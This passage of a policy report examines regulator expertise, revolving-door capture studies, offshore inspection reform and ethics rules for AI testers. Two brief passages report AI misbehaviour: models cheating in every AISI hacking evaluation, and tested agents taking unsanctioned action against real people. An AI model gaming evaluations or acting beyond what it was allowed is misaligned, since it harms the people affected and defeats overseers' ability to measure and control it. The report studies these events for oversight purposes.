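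Building the tests took AISI "thousands of hours", and much of what staff learn comes from this work and can't be learned from the final score alone. To build a hacking test, for example, they have to decide what a real attacker would want, construct a network that is realistically hard to attack, and make sure the task is possible. When a model fails, they have to work out whether it lacked the ability or was limited by the test.

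Two of AISI's findings from 2026 show what staff can learn from testing models. Testers usually limit how much computing power a model may use on a task, and AISI found that raising the limit changed how capable a model appeared and how fast the field seemed to be moving. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Testers could therefore underrate a new model if they kept last year's computing limit, or overrate it if they had never caught a model cheating.

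The tests themselves quickly become too easy. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by December both models had beaten the hardest network in every completed run, although it had better security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

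Once every new model passes a test, the test can no longer show which model is the most dangerous or how much further the models' abilities extend. AISI therefore has to keep building harder tests. This is expensive, but it forces staff to keep learning in a way that a refresher course would not.

### What depends on the companies

Some of this practice depends on the companies' goodwill. AISI says it has "priority access to top models", and it has tested several before release, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Companies also let it switch off safeguards, which it did for the December hacking tests because testers learn little about whether a model can attack a network if it refuses to try.

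Without that help, AISI could still test models that companies had released, and open models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open models were about as good at hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If AISI's staff could work only with open models, they would be practising on systems about half a year behind the best closed ones. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, those systems could complete tasks roughly a third to a half as long as the newest could. AISI's staff would lose some expertise as a result, but less than an official who stopped testing altogether.

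Testing also teaches staff more about what models can do than about how companies make them, so it does little to update what former company researchers knew when they left. Joint research with companies may help. In 2025, AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to study how easily an attacker could corrupt a model by planting harmful material in its training data. But in such projects, AISI's staff work alongside people whose models they test.

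### The cost in time and the danger of the experiments

Inspectors who also do research have less time to inspect. In 2017 the Select Agent Program had at most 55 inspectors. If each had spent one day a week on research, the programme would have lost the equivalent of up to 11 full-time inspectors. The Agriculture Department's part of the programme had only 11 inspector positions. Laboratories and their equipment also need funding every year, even when the agency has little work.

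The FDA's subcommittee proposed setting aside "protected time" for research. This helps only if managers respect it when they are short of staff and most want to use the time for other work. A small agency might do better to give research time to a few inspectors in the subjects that change fastest and have them teach the others. The biologics centre already does something like this, since only some of its reviewers run laboratories.

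A regulator that does its own research on a hazard can also cause an accident. The biologics centre's laboratories go up to biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, and its scientists use the highest level through collaborators. An accident in such a laboratory could harm people outside it, and the agency would have to explain a failure of the kind it exists to prevent. A regulator with its own laboratories also needs another body to inspect them, as CDC does. A pathogen regulator could avoid much of the danger by having its inspectors practise on a harmless relative of the anthrax bacterium. They could grow the spores, try to kill them and see how survivors escape detection. They would learn less about the dangerous strain, but inspectors mainly need to know how such work goes wrong.

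AI testers have less room for this compromise, because a weak model is a poor guide to what a strong one will do. In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes this partly to a risk judgement that AISI had not revisited "quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Few people outside the companies knew the newest models better than AISI's testers did. Working with the models kept their knowledge current but did not prompt them to reconsider a decision they had made when models were weaker.

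The agency could record the assumption behind each safety decision and have someone outside the testing team review the decision whenever a model does something no earlier model could. Under that rule, AISI would have had to review its precautions in April 2026, when a model first completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. A fixed review date would not suit every field, since a year is too long in AI and needlessly short for a reactor.

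## Does the revolving door make regulators lenient? The evidence

Keeping experts' knowledge current usually brings them closer to the companies they oversee, which often offer their best-paid next jobs. Critics fear that officials are lenient towards organisations that might hire them. Researchers have looked for this leniency among patent examiners, securities lawyers, bank supervisors and the heads of federal agencies, but hardly at all among people who oversee dangerous research.

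### Three predictions

The capture hypothesis is that officials trade leniency for the chance of a job. Sometimes they do so explicitly. Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official, went to prison after inflating the price of an aircraft lease with Boeing, which later employed her. More often, officials would make no deal but would avoid annoying someone they may soon ask for work. The hypothesis predicts that officials treat likely employers more gently than comparable organisations, especially when those employers are hiring.

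The human-capital hypothesis predicts that the revolving door makes regulators tougher. If companies hire former officials for their skill, an ambitious official will study the subject hard and win difficult cases to show employers that skill. In a 1995 model by the economist Yeon-Koo Che, officials work harder at regulation if employers pay for expertise, but spend their time making useful contacts if employers pay for influence.

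A third possibility is that officials profit from complexity. An official who has spent five years learning a rulebook that few outsiders understand can sell that knowledge, which is worth more if the rulebook is hard to follow. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) calls this "regulatory schooling". An official could be strict and fair in every case and still do harm by preferring complicated rules to simple ones that would work as well.

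These hypotheses can all be true of the same person. An official might be tougher than their colleagues in general and still be soft on one company. A study that compares officials who leave with officials who stay therefore cannot show whether the leavers favoured their future employers. To test that, researchers need to know who made each decision, which organisation it affected and who later hired the official. Ideally, cases would be assigned to officials at random, and later events would show whether each decision was right. Testing for needless complexity is harder still, because someone has to judge how complicated the rules needed to be.

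### Favouring a future employer

Patent examination comes closest to meeting these conditions. Most inventors pay a law firm to file their applications. The US Patent and Trademark Office assigns applications more or less at random to examiners within a narrow technical group, and each examiner decides almost alone, because busy supervisors tend to approve the examiners' decisions. After two years, an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000. Examiners with a law degree can earn a starting salary of up to $160,000 at the firms whose applications they have been judging.

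*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to their future employers, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The lowest figure comes from the strictest comparison, which accounts for examiners who are lenient with everyone and for firms that file unusually good applications.

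Two findings count against an innocent explanation, in which an examiner admires a firm's work, approves its applications for that reason, and later wants to join it. First, examiners were also more generous, by about five percentage points, to firms that never hired them but had offices in the same postal district as their eventual employer. Second, the favouritism averaged 7.4 points in years of weak job growth and 16 in years of strong growth, although an examiner's admiration for a firm should not depend on the state of the economy.

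Patent examiners who later left for law firms also granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where many of them would look for work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not favour firms near their universities. This suggests that job prospects influenced the leavers more than affection for the area, since the examiners who stayed presumably had fond memories too. Affection for a place can still bias people who are not looking for a job there. Credit analysts gave better ratings to municipal bonds from their home states, which the researchers attributed to fond memories, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

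The extra patents seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21 to 27 per cent less often than others. Citations are a rough measure of a patent's importance. But the examiners who left were not bad at their jobs, as the patents they granted to other firms received about 6 to 9 per cent more citations than those their colleagues granted. Elisabeth Kempf found a similar pattern among privately employed credit analysts. Those who left for investment banks had been more accurate than their peers overall, but less accurate about the banks that hired them.

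Two studies suggest that the problem extends beyond patents. *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, by Emery and Faccio, summarises research by Tenekedjieva, which found that state insurance commissioners who later joined the industry had been more lenient in overseeing insurers' finances. Katic (2015), in *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door*, studied a case closer to research hazards, the US Department of Agriculture's approvals of genetically modified seeds from 1995 to 2010. Companies that later hired an official had received more favourable treatment, including faster approvals, while that official was still at the department. The advantage disappeared once the official joined the company. If it had come from the official's expertise, it should have begun with the hire.

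Katic's result is less secure than the one for patents. Companies with a poor record at the department were the most likely to form these ties, and an unusually poor record tends to improve even without them. A fast approval may also be a sound one, and the seed data include nothing like patent citations to check whether it was.

### Strictness as a way to show skill

The best evidence for the human-capital hypothesis comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

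About 31 per cent of the lawyers left for private law firms. As a group, they had been about as tough as the rest, but those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher. Cases handled by lawyers whose future employer was at the 75th percentile for such work had brought in 28 per cent more damages than cases handled by lawyers whose future employer was at the median. They were also 6.8 per cent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 per cent more likely to include charges against the chief executive. The capture hypothesis predicts the opposite, because specialist defence firms stood to gain most from a lenient SEC.

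The study could not test whether lawyers favoured their own future employers, because none of them joined a firm they had faced in one of the cases. It also covers only cases that the SEC brought. The agency does not disclose whom it investigated without bringing a case, and dropping an investigation is the favour a lawyer could do with the least risk of discovery. deHaan acknowledged to Chicago Booth that the lawyers who left might have picked the cases that were easiest to win.

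DeHaan and colleagues found some hints of leniency. SEC lawyers who went on to specialist firms were less likely to have criminal proceedings in their cases if they worked in Washington, where they had more access to senior officials. Lawyers in their last year at the SEC charged fewer chief executives, and companies paid lower damages when their defence firms employed more former SEC lawyers. But each pattern appeared in only one of the three measures of toughness, and a study that runs this many tests will produce a few results like these by chance. When the researchers compared 15 lawyers' final-year cases with their earlier ones, they found no difference.

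A later study suggests, by contrast, that the hope of an easy move to industry did make lawyers at the SEC more lenient. US law restricts officials' later work more tightly once their pay passes a certain level. According to Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that SEC lawyers brought more enforcement actions after the stricter limits began to apply to them. The study followed the same lawyers over time, so differences in talent cannot explain the result, but a pay rise can also bring more responsibility and therefore more cases.

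Evidence from banking is broader but less conclusive. Lucca and colleagues collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. More of them left for the private sector in periods and states with stricter enforcement against banks. If banks hired officials as a reward for leniency, departures should have fallen when enforcement was strict. But banks in trouble with their regulators also need staff who understand the rules, and would hire former officials whether or not they had been lenient. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent".

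The CVs are more informative about how long officials stay. About 12 per cent of those who began working in bank regulation in 1988 left within three years, compared with 36 per cent of those who began two decades later. People with more education tended to leave sooner. The true increase may be smaller, because someone who spent a single year at a regulator in 1988 may have left it off a CV written decades later.

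Early departures harm an agency even if all its officials are fair. If an agency took as long as the NRC to train inspectors and lost recruits as fast as the later bank regulators did, more than a third of its recruits would leave before doing 18 months of work as trained inspectors.

### What companies buy

The human-capital hypothesis depends on companies paying for skill, and there is some evidence that they do. Shive and Forster's *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) found that financial firms became less risky in the quarter after they hired a former regulator, and did more to manage their risks. The effect was strongest for recruits from the agencies that supervise such risks directly. A firm may already have decided to become safer and hired the official as part of that plan, but it would still have been paying for expertise.

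*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* found that share prices rose by an average of 0.6 per cent relative to the industry on the day a firm announced one of these appointments. This does not help to decide between the hypotheses, because shareholders would welcome either a skilled risk manager or someone with connections at the regulator.

Other companies seem to have benefited from their lawyers' connections at the SEC. When the SEC questions a company's published filings, the company can defend them or amend them. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that companies that used former SEC lawyers had about 32 per cent lower odds of amending their filings than companies that used other lawyers. Lawyers who had recently left the SEC accounted for the difference, which the researchers attribute to these lawyers'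 familiarity with former colleagues. Recent leavers also know the agency's current practice best, so skill may explain part of the difference.

Emery and Faccio found a similar time limit in government purchasing. They examined 12,869 companies and former officials of 187 federal agencies. When a company appointed someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency in a given year rose by roughly 74 to 87 per cent. Appointing someone who had left earlier made no difference. Emery and Faccio regard this as evidence that companies pay for knowledge. The public may not benefit, though, because the same companies became more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts and obtained price increases that were 24 per cent larger.

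Bien and Prasad found that 15 of the 55 doctors who reviewed cancer drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010 later worked or consulted for drug companies. This is the best-known figure from medicine, and people often read too much into it. It shows that the reviewers had a possible reason to be lenient, but not whether they were. Finding out would require comparing how these 15 and the other 40 judged similar drugs.

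The temptation also varies within the agency. In *The availability of jobs in the biopharmaceutical industry is 45-fold greater*, Kaestner and Prasad (2017) counted advertisements in medical journals and found that those for drug-company jobs were 45 times as common for specialists in cancer and blood disease as for other medical specialists. If job prospects sway reviewers, cancer drugs should get the most lenient reviews, after allowing for how badly patients need them.

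### Complicated rules

The complexity hypothesis is the least tested. Duchin and Wang studied the heads of 50 federal agencies and more than 126,000 federal rules. Agencies whose heads had moved between government and industry were 45 to 60 per cent more likely to issue rules of above-average complexity. The researchers measured a rule's complexity by its length, the frequency of words such as "must", and the frequency of words such as "if" and "or". These agencies also took 53 per cent more enforcement actions a year and imposed almost six times as much in penalties.

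These results count against the idea that a career in industry makes agency heads inactive. But a word count doesn't show whether a rule is needlessly complicated or just covers a complicated subject, and a few huge settlements can account for most of a penalty total. The April 2024 draft also gives the number of agency heads as about 500 in one place and 1,338 in another, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

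Lower-ranking officials may behave differently. Emery and Faccio report that Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found that agency employees who later moved to industry issued fewer rules than those who stayed, and that the leavers' rules cost less to comply with. That is the opposite of what the complexity hypothesis predicts. Rules that are cheap to comply with might be lenient or just well designed, and compliance costs alone do not show which.

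### Why the findings differ

| Officials | How they decide | What the researchers compared | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners (Tabakovic and Wollmann) | Almost alone, with little publicity | The same examiner's treatment of different law firms | More lenient to future employers |
| SEC lawyers (deHaan and colleagues) | Usually in teams, in open court | Lawyers who left for law firms and other lawyers | Tougher if they joined specialist defence firms |
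| Bank regulators (Lucca and colleagues) | Through formal action by an agency | Periods and states with more or less enforcement | More departures when enforcement was strict |
| Agency heads (Duchin and Wang) | By directing an agency's work | Heads with and without careers in industry | Stricter, with more complex rules |

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Only the patent study examined how officials treated the firms that later hired them, and it found leniency. The others tested whether people who move between government and industry are tougher in general. The results are compatible, since the departing patent examiners did good work on everyone else's applications.

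Whether the revolving door makes regulators lenient probably depends partly on the job. A patent examiner has wide discretion in each case, and the law firm that benefits may be the only outsider who notices. SEC cases had more than two lawyers on average and as many as nine, and charging a chief executive can make the news. Officials who want to impress future employers would do best to be tough in visible cases and save leniency for those where only the employer would notice. Both main studies fit this pattern, but they cover only two agencies, which is a limited basis for generalising.

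The number of possible employers also matters. An SEC lawyer can antagonise several law firms and still have many others to work for. Patent examiners also have many options, but they often know which city they want to live in. That may be why their generosity extended to other firms nearby.

Movement between government and industry also varies widely by agency. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Eckstein, Granov and Shillo report that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executives they examined at America's largest listed companies had worked in government. Many came from the armed forces and the Federal Reserve, but few or none came from the Federal Aviation Administration or the Environmental Protection Agency. They argue that policy should depend on the agency, the official's rank and the new job. But their count would miss an aviation inspector who became an engineer at Boeing, so it is weak evidence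 about technical staff.

### People who arrive from industry

Most of this research is about people leaving government. An agency that hires former laboratory staff needs to know how people behave after they arrive from industry, and the few studies of that question disagree.

The oldest evidence comes from studies of the commissioners who regulate American broadcasting. In 1979 Gormley found that commissioners with a background in the industry tended to decide in its favour. In 1986 Cohen followed commissioners over time and found that their background made little difference to their votes, according to Emery and Faccio. But he found that commissioners who later joined the industry voted with it more in their final year. In both studies it is difficult to separate the effects of a commissioner's career and party.

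deHaan and colleagues had information about earlier careers for only 195 of their 666 pairings of a lawyer with a case. In 141 of these, the lawyer had come to the SEC from a private law firm. Those lawyers were neither tougher nor more lenient than the others. The sample is small enough to hide a moderate effect. Defence lawyers also serve many clients, so they may feel less loyalty to the companies they prosecute than an engineer would feel to a former employer.

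Duchin and Wang found that agencies whose heads had worked in the private sector scored 17 per cent higher on a measure of rule-making that weights each rule by its importance. But Katic found that seed companies received more favourable treatment when one of their former employees worked at the Department of Agriculture. She suggests that these officials continued to see the issues as their old employer did. On this evidence, regulators from industry are not especially likely to be lenient towards the industry as a whole. Katic's is the only one of these studies that examines whether they are lenient towards their former employers.

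Many people who arrive from industry will also go back. Duchin and Wang found that agency heads who had worked in the private sector were more than twice as likely as other heads to join it when they stepped down. An agency that recruits from companies should therefore expect more of its staff to be considering future jobs there, even though the senior people known to have left AISI went elsewhere.

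### Cultural capture

Researchers use the term cultural capture when officials share an industry's assumptions without wanting anything in return. Such officials would question an argument less if it came from a respected former colleague than if it came from a campaigner.

Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, consider the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive and look for capture instead among the heads of the SEC's divisions, who may bring an industry's biases with them. Division heads influence which problems a whole agency takes seriously, so their biases could have wide effects without ever appearing in a comparison of individual cases.

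The SEC's enforcement lawyers often move to firms that defend companies, but hardly ever to or from firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders, according to an article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. None of the enforcement lawyers it identified as working at the SEC in 2015 left for traditional shareholder-side work, and none of the enforcement division's middle or senior managers in January 2020 had done such work before. This pattern may reflect cultural capture, since people who have all worked on the same side may share a view of what counts as a serious offence. But it is evidence only of where the lawyers have worked, and the SEC lawyers who joined specialist defence firms had been tougher in court. Even so, lawyers could prosecute hard in the cases they brought while agreeing with defence firms about which cases were not worth bringing.

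The shortage of statistical evidence for cultural capture is a poor reason to think it rare, because standard research methods would miss it even if it were common. An official who shares the industry's outlook will be equally lenient to every company, so comparing how that official treats different companies won't reveal the leniency. If the whole agency shares the outlook, comparing officials won't reveal it either. Only a comparison with outsiders will, for instance when another country reaches a different conclusion from similar facts, as France did about inspecting reactor nozzles.

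### Pathogen laboratories and AI companies

Regulators of research hazards make too few decisions for anyone to repeat the patent study on them. Suppose officials approve 63 per cent of requests, as patent examiners do, but 73 per cent of those from their future employers. A researcher would need about 340 decisions on requests from future employers, and as many on other requests, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, and few of those laboratories will ever hire their inspector. AISI tested just over 30 systems in its first two years.

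Researchers would also struggle to tell whether a decision had been too lenient. A weak patent attracts few citations, but a laboratory with an unsafe procedure can go for years without an accident. Even a small bias could matter, because one unsafe approval may do more damage than thousands of bad patents. Averages from other fields are a poor guide to how often an official would be lenient in a case that dangerous.

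AI testers are probably more tempted to be lenient than inspectors of pathogen laboratories, because the leading AI companies can offer them several times their present salary, while few laboratories could offer inspectors that much. If only five of these companies were hiring, a tester who offended one would lose a fifth of those potential employers, and more if the companies' staff talked to one another.

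The human-capital hypothesis, however, fits AI testing unusually well. A tester who breaks through a model's safeguards has shown the skill that the companies' safety teams need, and AISI publishes many of its results. Testers therefore have a career reason to find serious faults, but less reason to be strict about choices that outsiders cannot see, such as which abilities to test, how long to keep trying after a model fails a task, and how alarming to make the summary.

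Regulatory staff can also show skill and be lenient in the same report. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann compare a patent examiner to an academic reviewer who analyses a paper's weaknesses expertly and then dismisses them. An AI tester could likewise describe a dangerous ability in impressive detail and then conclude that the company's precautions were adequate, and a future employer would like both the detail and the conclusion.

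None of these studies examined shareholdings, which create a simpler incentive than job prospects. An official may improve their job prospects by being tough, but they gain from owning shares in a company only if it does well. A tester who held $2 million of shares in a former employer would lose $20,000 if a bad report reduced their value by one per cent. The same tester might gain from a harsh report on a competitor. The reassuring results about SEC lawyers do not apply to recruits who keep their shares, because showing skill does not offset either motive.

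An agency could collect some evidence itself. For a sample of cases, it could ask two people, one who had worked for the company and one who had not, to judge the same test results and record their opinions before discussing them. A few dozen pairs would reveal only a large bias, but each disagreement would be useful straight away because it would show the agency a judgement that depended on who made it.

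## Rules that protect independence, and what they cost in expertise

An agency has to set limits on its staff's ties to industry long before it has good evidence about how those ties affect them. It can make recruits sell their shares, keep them off their former employer's cases, impose waiting periods, or forbid job negotiations while a case is open. It can also mix people of different backgrounds on each team and publish the reasons for its decisions. None of these measures rules out regulatory capture, and a few deter the specialists an agency most wants.

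### What each safeguard blocks

Making recruits sell their shares removes the simplest motive for leniency, but not the influence of friendship, habit or the hope of a future job. The requirement mainly deters people who joined a successful company early and expect its value to keep rising. They may also have to give up shares the company has promised but not yet handed over. US law reduces the loss by letting officials postpone the tax on a sale the government requires. The rule also protects independence only if someone enforces it. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General found that the department's ethics office knew about an administrative judge's prohibited holdings when the judge joined, but took almost ten years to address them.

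Recusal means standing aside from a decision because of a personal or financial tie. If specialists stand aside from their former employer's cases, they cannot favour old colleagues or defend their own earlier work. They can still be harsh on that employer's competitors, or judge every company by the habits they learned at one. Recusal deters few applicants because they lose no money and can still do most of the job. However, the agency can't use these specialists on the company they know best.

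A cooling-off period bars people who leave a company or a regulator from working for the other side, or on matters concerning it, for a set time. If recruits have to spend two years away from industry before they join a regulator, their loyalties weaken, but their knowledge also becomes dated. Few people can go that long without a salary, so most recruits would come through a university or a non-profit. When people leave the regulator, a cooling-off period delays any reward for leniency and stops companies from hiring them for their fresh contacts. Judging by Emery and Faccio's study of government contracts, two years would cover most of the period when contacts are valuable. However, a company can still hold a job open until the period ends. These restrictions deter mid-career specialists most, because they are the most likely to want to return to industry.

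Regulators lose less expertise by banning officials from negotiating jobs with a company while deciding its case, because the ban is unlikely to put off many applicants. Officials who start job talks with a company must tell their manager and hand over its cases. This stops the most blatant exchanges of favours, but it doesn't stop an official from going easy on a company for a year before applying for a job there.

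On a mixed team, an inspector with ties to the company works beside a colleague who has none, so the inspector can't quietly drop a finding out of sympathy. This fails if both trained in the same industry, and it takes two people to do work that one could do. When an agency publishes the reasons for its decisions, rival companies and academics can see a lenient one and may know enough to challenge it. But trade secrets and security limit what the agency can publish, and its reasons won't mention a test it never thought to run. Both measures place little burden on people applying to work at the agency, though some may dislike having outsiders scrutinize their judgements.

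### Offshore drilling inspectors before 2010

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, was responsible for inspecting such rigs. Almost everyone who understood the work had learned it from the companies the agency regulated, and regulators of research hazards have the same kind of difficulty.

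The US offshore oil and gas regulator had 55 inspectors in the Gulf for about 3,100 production platforms and 100 drilling rigs, or one for every 58 sites, and five inspectors on the Pacific coast for 23 platforms. These figures come from the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010), which drew on interviews with more than 140 employees and two staff surveys. The agency had no formal programme for training or certifying inspectors, so it looked for recruits who had already worked in oil and gas. They learned the job by working with older inspectors for two months to two and a half years, or by taking industry-run courses. Only 39 per cent of the inspectors surveyed thought they had received enough training to do the job effectively. Some relied on company staff to explain the equipment they were inspecting.

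Hiring from industry had therefore not given the agency a practitioner's knowledge of the newest work. The share of the Gulf's drilling rigs in deep water rose from 19 to 37 per cent between 2000 and 2009, and experience on old shallow-water platforms was only partly useful in deep water. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the spill, said that inspectors had "failed utterly to keep abreast" of deepwater technology, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010).

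The inspectors were also close to the people they inspected. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) examined the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, where inspectors had accepted meals, entry to shooting contests and, in two cases, a trip by private plane to a college football game. "Obviously, we're all oil industry," the office's manager told investigators. Many inspectors had known company staff since childhood. One emailed that he took gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway", though he later denied giving anything in return. If the email was accurate, he was lenient because of the friendship, and a ban on gifts would have done little to change that.

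Gift-taking fell sharply after the agency dismissed a regional supervisor over a gift in January 2007. But in June and July 2008 an inspector carried out four inspections of one company's platforms while negotiating a job with the company, which he later accepted. Federal prosecutors declined to bring a case.

### The recusal rule of 2010

After the disaster, the agency was renamed and Michael Bromwich became its director. His 2010 *Policy Regarding Interference with the Performance of Official Duties* barred offshore inspectors from any work concerning a former employer for two years after they had left it. New recruits had to list their past jobs so that managers could check the dates. Inspectors also had to ask to stand aside if a relative or personal friend worked for the operator or drilling contractor.

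Bromwich defined a friend as someone with whom the inspector had a significant personal connection and regular social contact. A neighbour the inspector only chatted with did not count. In towns where much of the population worked in oil, a wider definition might have left nobody to do the inspections.

Inspectors who discovered a friend on a platform had to finish the inspection and report the friendship afterwards. If managers then recused the inspector, another had to go out and repeat the work. That could be expensive, because in 2019 the Gulf region spent more than twice as much on helicopters as on inspectors' labour.

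The policy also required inspectors to report any company employee or supervisor of their own who tried to pressure them. Before 2010, platform staff had made remarks such as "there goes my bonus" when an inspector was about to record a violation, and about a third of the inspectors surveyed felt that their district managers did not support them. A reporting rule gives inspectors some protection from companies, but it helps less if managers side with the company, although reports went to a separate investigations unit within a day.

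The rule did not limit which jobs inspectors could take next. It also did not address assumptions shared across the industry, since former drillers could inspect any company except their most recent employer. POGO (2010), a group that monitors the US government, welcomed the restrictions but objected that they covered only offshore inspectors, not the rest of the Interior Department.

### Pay, vacancies and competence after the reforms

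In 2011 the government split the agency, giving leasing to one bureau and safety to another, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. Both struggled to compete with oil companies for staff. Most of the Interior oil and gas offices that GAO surveyed for a 2014 report had continuing trouble filling vacancies, particularly for petroleum engineers and geologists.

From 2012, Congress let the department pay certain staff up to 25 per cent above basic pay, and by 2015 the limit in 11 states was 35 per cent. The number of people receiving retention payments at the safety bureau and its onshore counterpart rose from 14 to 346 over the two years to 2014, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas Oversight* (2016). Officials believed the money had helped, but a downturn in the oil industry had also reduced companies' hiring, and the department had not evaluated the payments' effect.

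By October 2019 the bureau had filled all but four of its 97 posts for Gulf inspectors below the rank of supervisor. It had about 120 inspectors in total that year, roughly twice as many as in 2010, and usually sent them out in teams of two to four, according to the National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program* (2021).

The evidence on competence is weaker. In 2016 inspectors still did not have to pass an exam or earn a certificate, although two official reviews had recommended certification in 2010. The safety bureau had six full-time training staff, compared with 59 at its onshore counterpart. By 2019 almost 90 per cent of its inspectors had reached one of the top two of four performance levels. But consultants had found that supervisors often certified inspectors at their own discretion, without a consistent standard, and the National Academies noted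 that inspectors never had to requalify. A supervisor from the same industry as the inspector could therefore pass on that industry's habits when certifying the inspector.

The government has since undone part of the reform by merging the two bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration in July 2026. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* defends the merger by arguing that the disaster was caused mainly by companies' failures, not by the old agency's organisation. That may be right about the explosion, but the presidential commission also concluded that combining leasing with safety left the old agency more exposed to outside pressure. *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reported that the two bureaus' staff had fallen from 1,500 to about 1,000. The head of offshore safety in Alaska wrote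 publicly that cuts had left his office "below sustainable levels", and the administration put him on leave after the comment made news.

### The rules for people moving between AI companies and government

US officials commit a crime if they take a substantial part in a specific matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, or of an organisation with which the official is negotiating a job, count as the official's own. A separate ethics regulation normally bars new officials from working on a former employer's cases for a year, unless the agency authorises it. The regulation covers only matters that involve specific parties, so a recruit from an AI company could help write a testing standard that every company, including the old employer, would have to meet.

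After leaving government, officials may never represent anyone before it on a specific case they worked on, and senior officials must wait a year before lobbying their old agency. They can usually still take a job at a company they oversaw and advise it in private. These laws apply to employees of CAISI, the AI testing body within the Commerce Department, so a CAISI tester could join a company whose model they had tested, provided they stopped working on its models once job talks began.

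Britain's Business Appointment Rules cover civil servants of every grade and can delay an official's move to an outside job or attach conditions to it. Departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025). In October 2025 the government closed the committee that had advised on the most senior cases. The Commission now advises on officials at director general level and above, and the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards deals with former ministers. Thomas-Symonds (2025), announcing the change as a Cabinet Office minister, said ministers who seriously broke the rules would have to repay their severance.

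The reform changes little for an ordinary researcher at AISI. Their application to take a company job would still go to their own department, which may also want good relations with that company. Markson (2025), in *Reforms alone not enough warns final Acoba chair*, reported the day after the old committee closed that its last chair, Isabel Doverty, wanted simpler, stronger rules and more commitment from departments.

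British civil servants must also declare shareholdings they could profit from through their official position, and must stay out of decisions that could affect the value of their investments. The AI Security Institute's careers page gives applicants details of pensions, visas and security vetting, but does not mention shares, recusal or limits on later jobs. This omission matters more because the page also mentions secondments and consulting contracts, and secondees and consultants may still work for a company with an interest in the results. A researcher with valuable shares would need to know the rules before deciding whether to apply.

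The EU's staff rules, which apply to the European Commission's AI Office, bar officials from dealing with matters in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. Officials must also tell the Commission about any new job in the two years after they leave. The Commission can forbid the job or impose conditions if the work is related to their last three years of service and could conflict with its legitimate interests. On paper, the EU has more control over where an ordinary tester works next than the United States does.

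None of these general rules requires an agency to publish an ordinary tester's shareholdings or the number of assessments from which its testers have recused themselves. In the United States, most officials below the senior ranks who must disclose their finances do so confidentially. Privacy is a fair reason not to publish a junior researcher's investments, but it is not a reason to withhold a yearly count of recusals for each company. That count would show outsiders whether the agency still had enough people free to assess the company.

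### Ten specialists and three companies

Suppose an agency has ten specialists and oversees three companies, A, B and C. Four have just arrived from A, where they trained frontier models. The other six came from universities and the intelligence agencies and have never worked for any of the companies. The agency adopts the offshore regulator's rule, so recruits cannot work on a former employer's cases for two years.

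For those two years, all ten people can assess B and C, but only six can assess A, and none of those six has ever trained a frontier model. A therefore gets the least experienced assessors, although it supplied most of the agency's experience, while B and C have to open their models to four former A employees. If access is voluntary, as it is at AISI, B and C might respond by sharing less.

The agency could stagger its hiring, taking one person from A each year and keeping each for four years. Once four people were in place, two of them would always have passed the two-year mark. The agency could also recruit from all three companies. The table compares the options. For people who arrive together, it counts the first two years.

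| | Four from A, arriving together | Four from A, arriving a year apart | Two from A and one each from B and C, arriving together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists who can assess A | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Of these, people who have trained frontier models | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Specialists who can assess B | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Of these, people who have trained frontier models | 4 | 4 | 3 |

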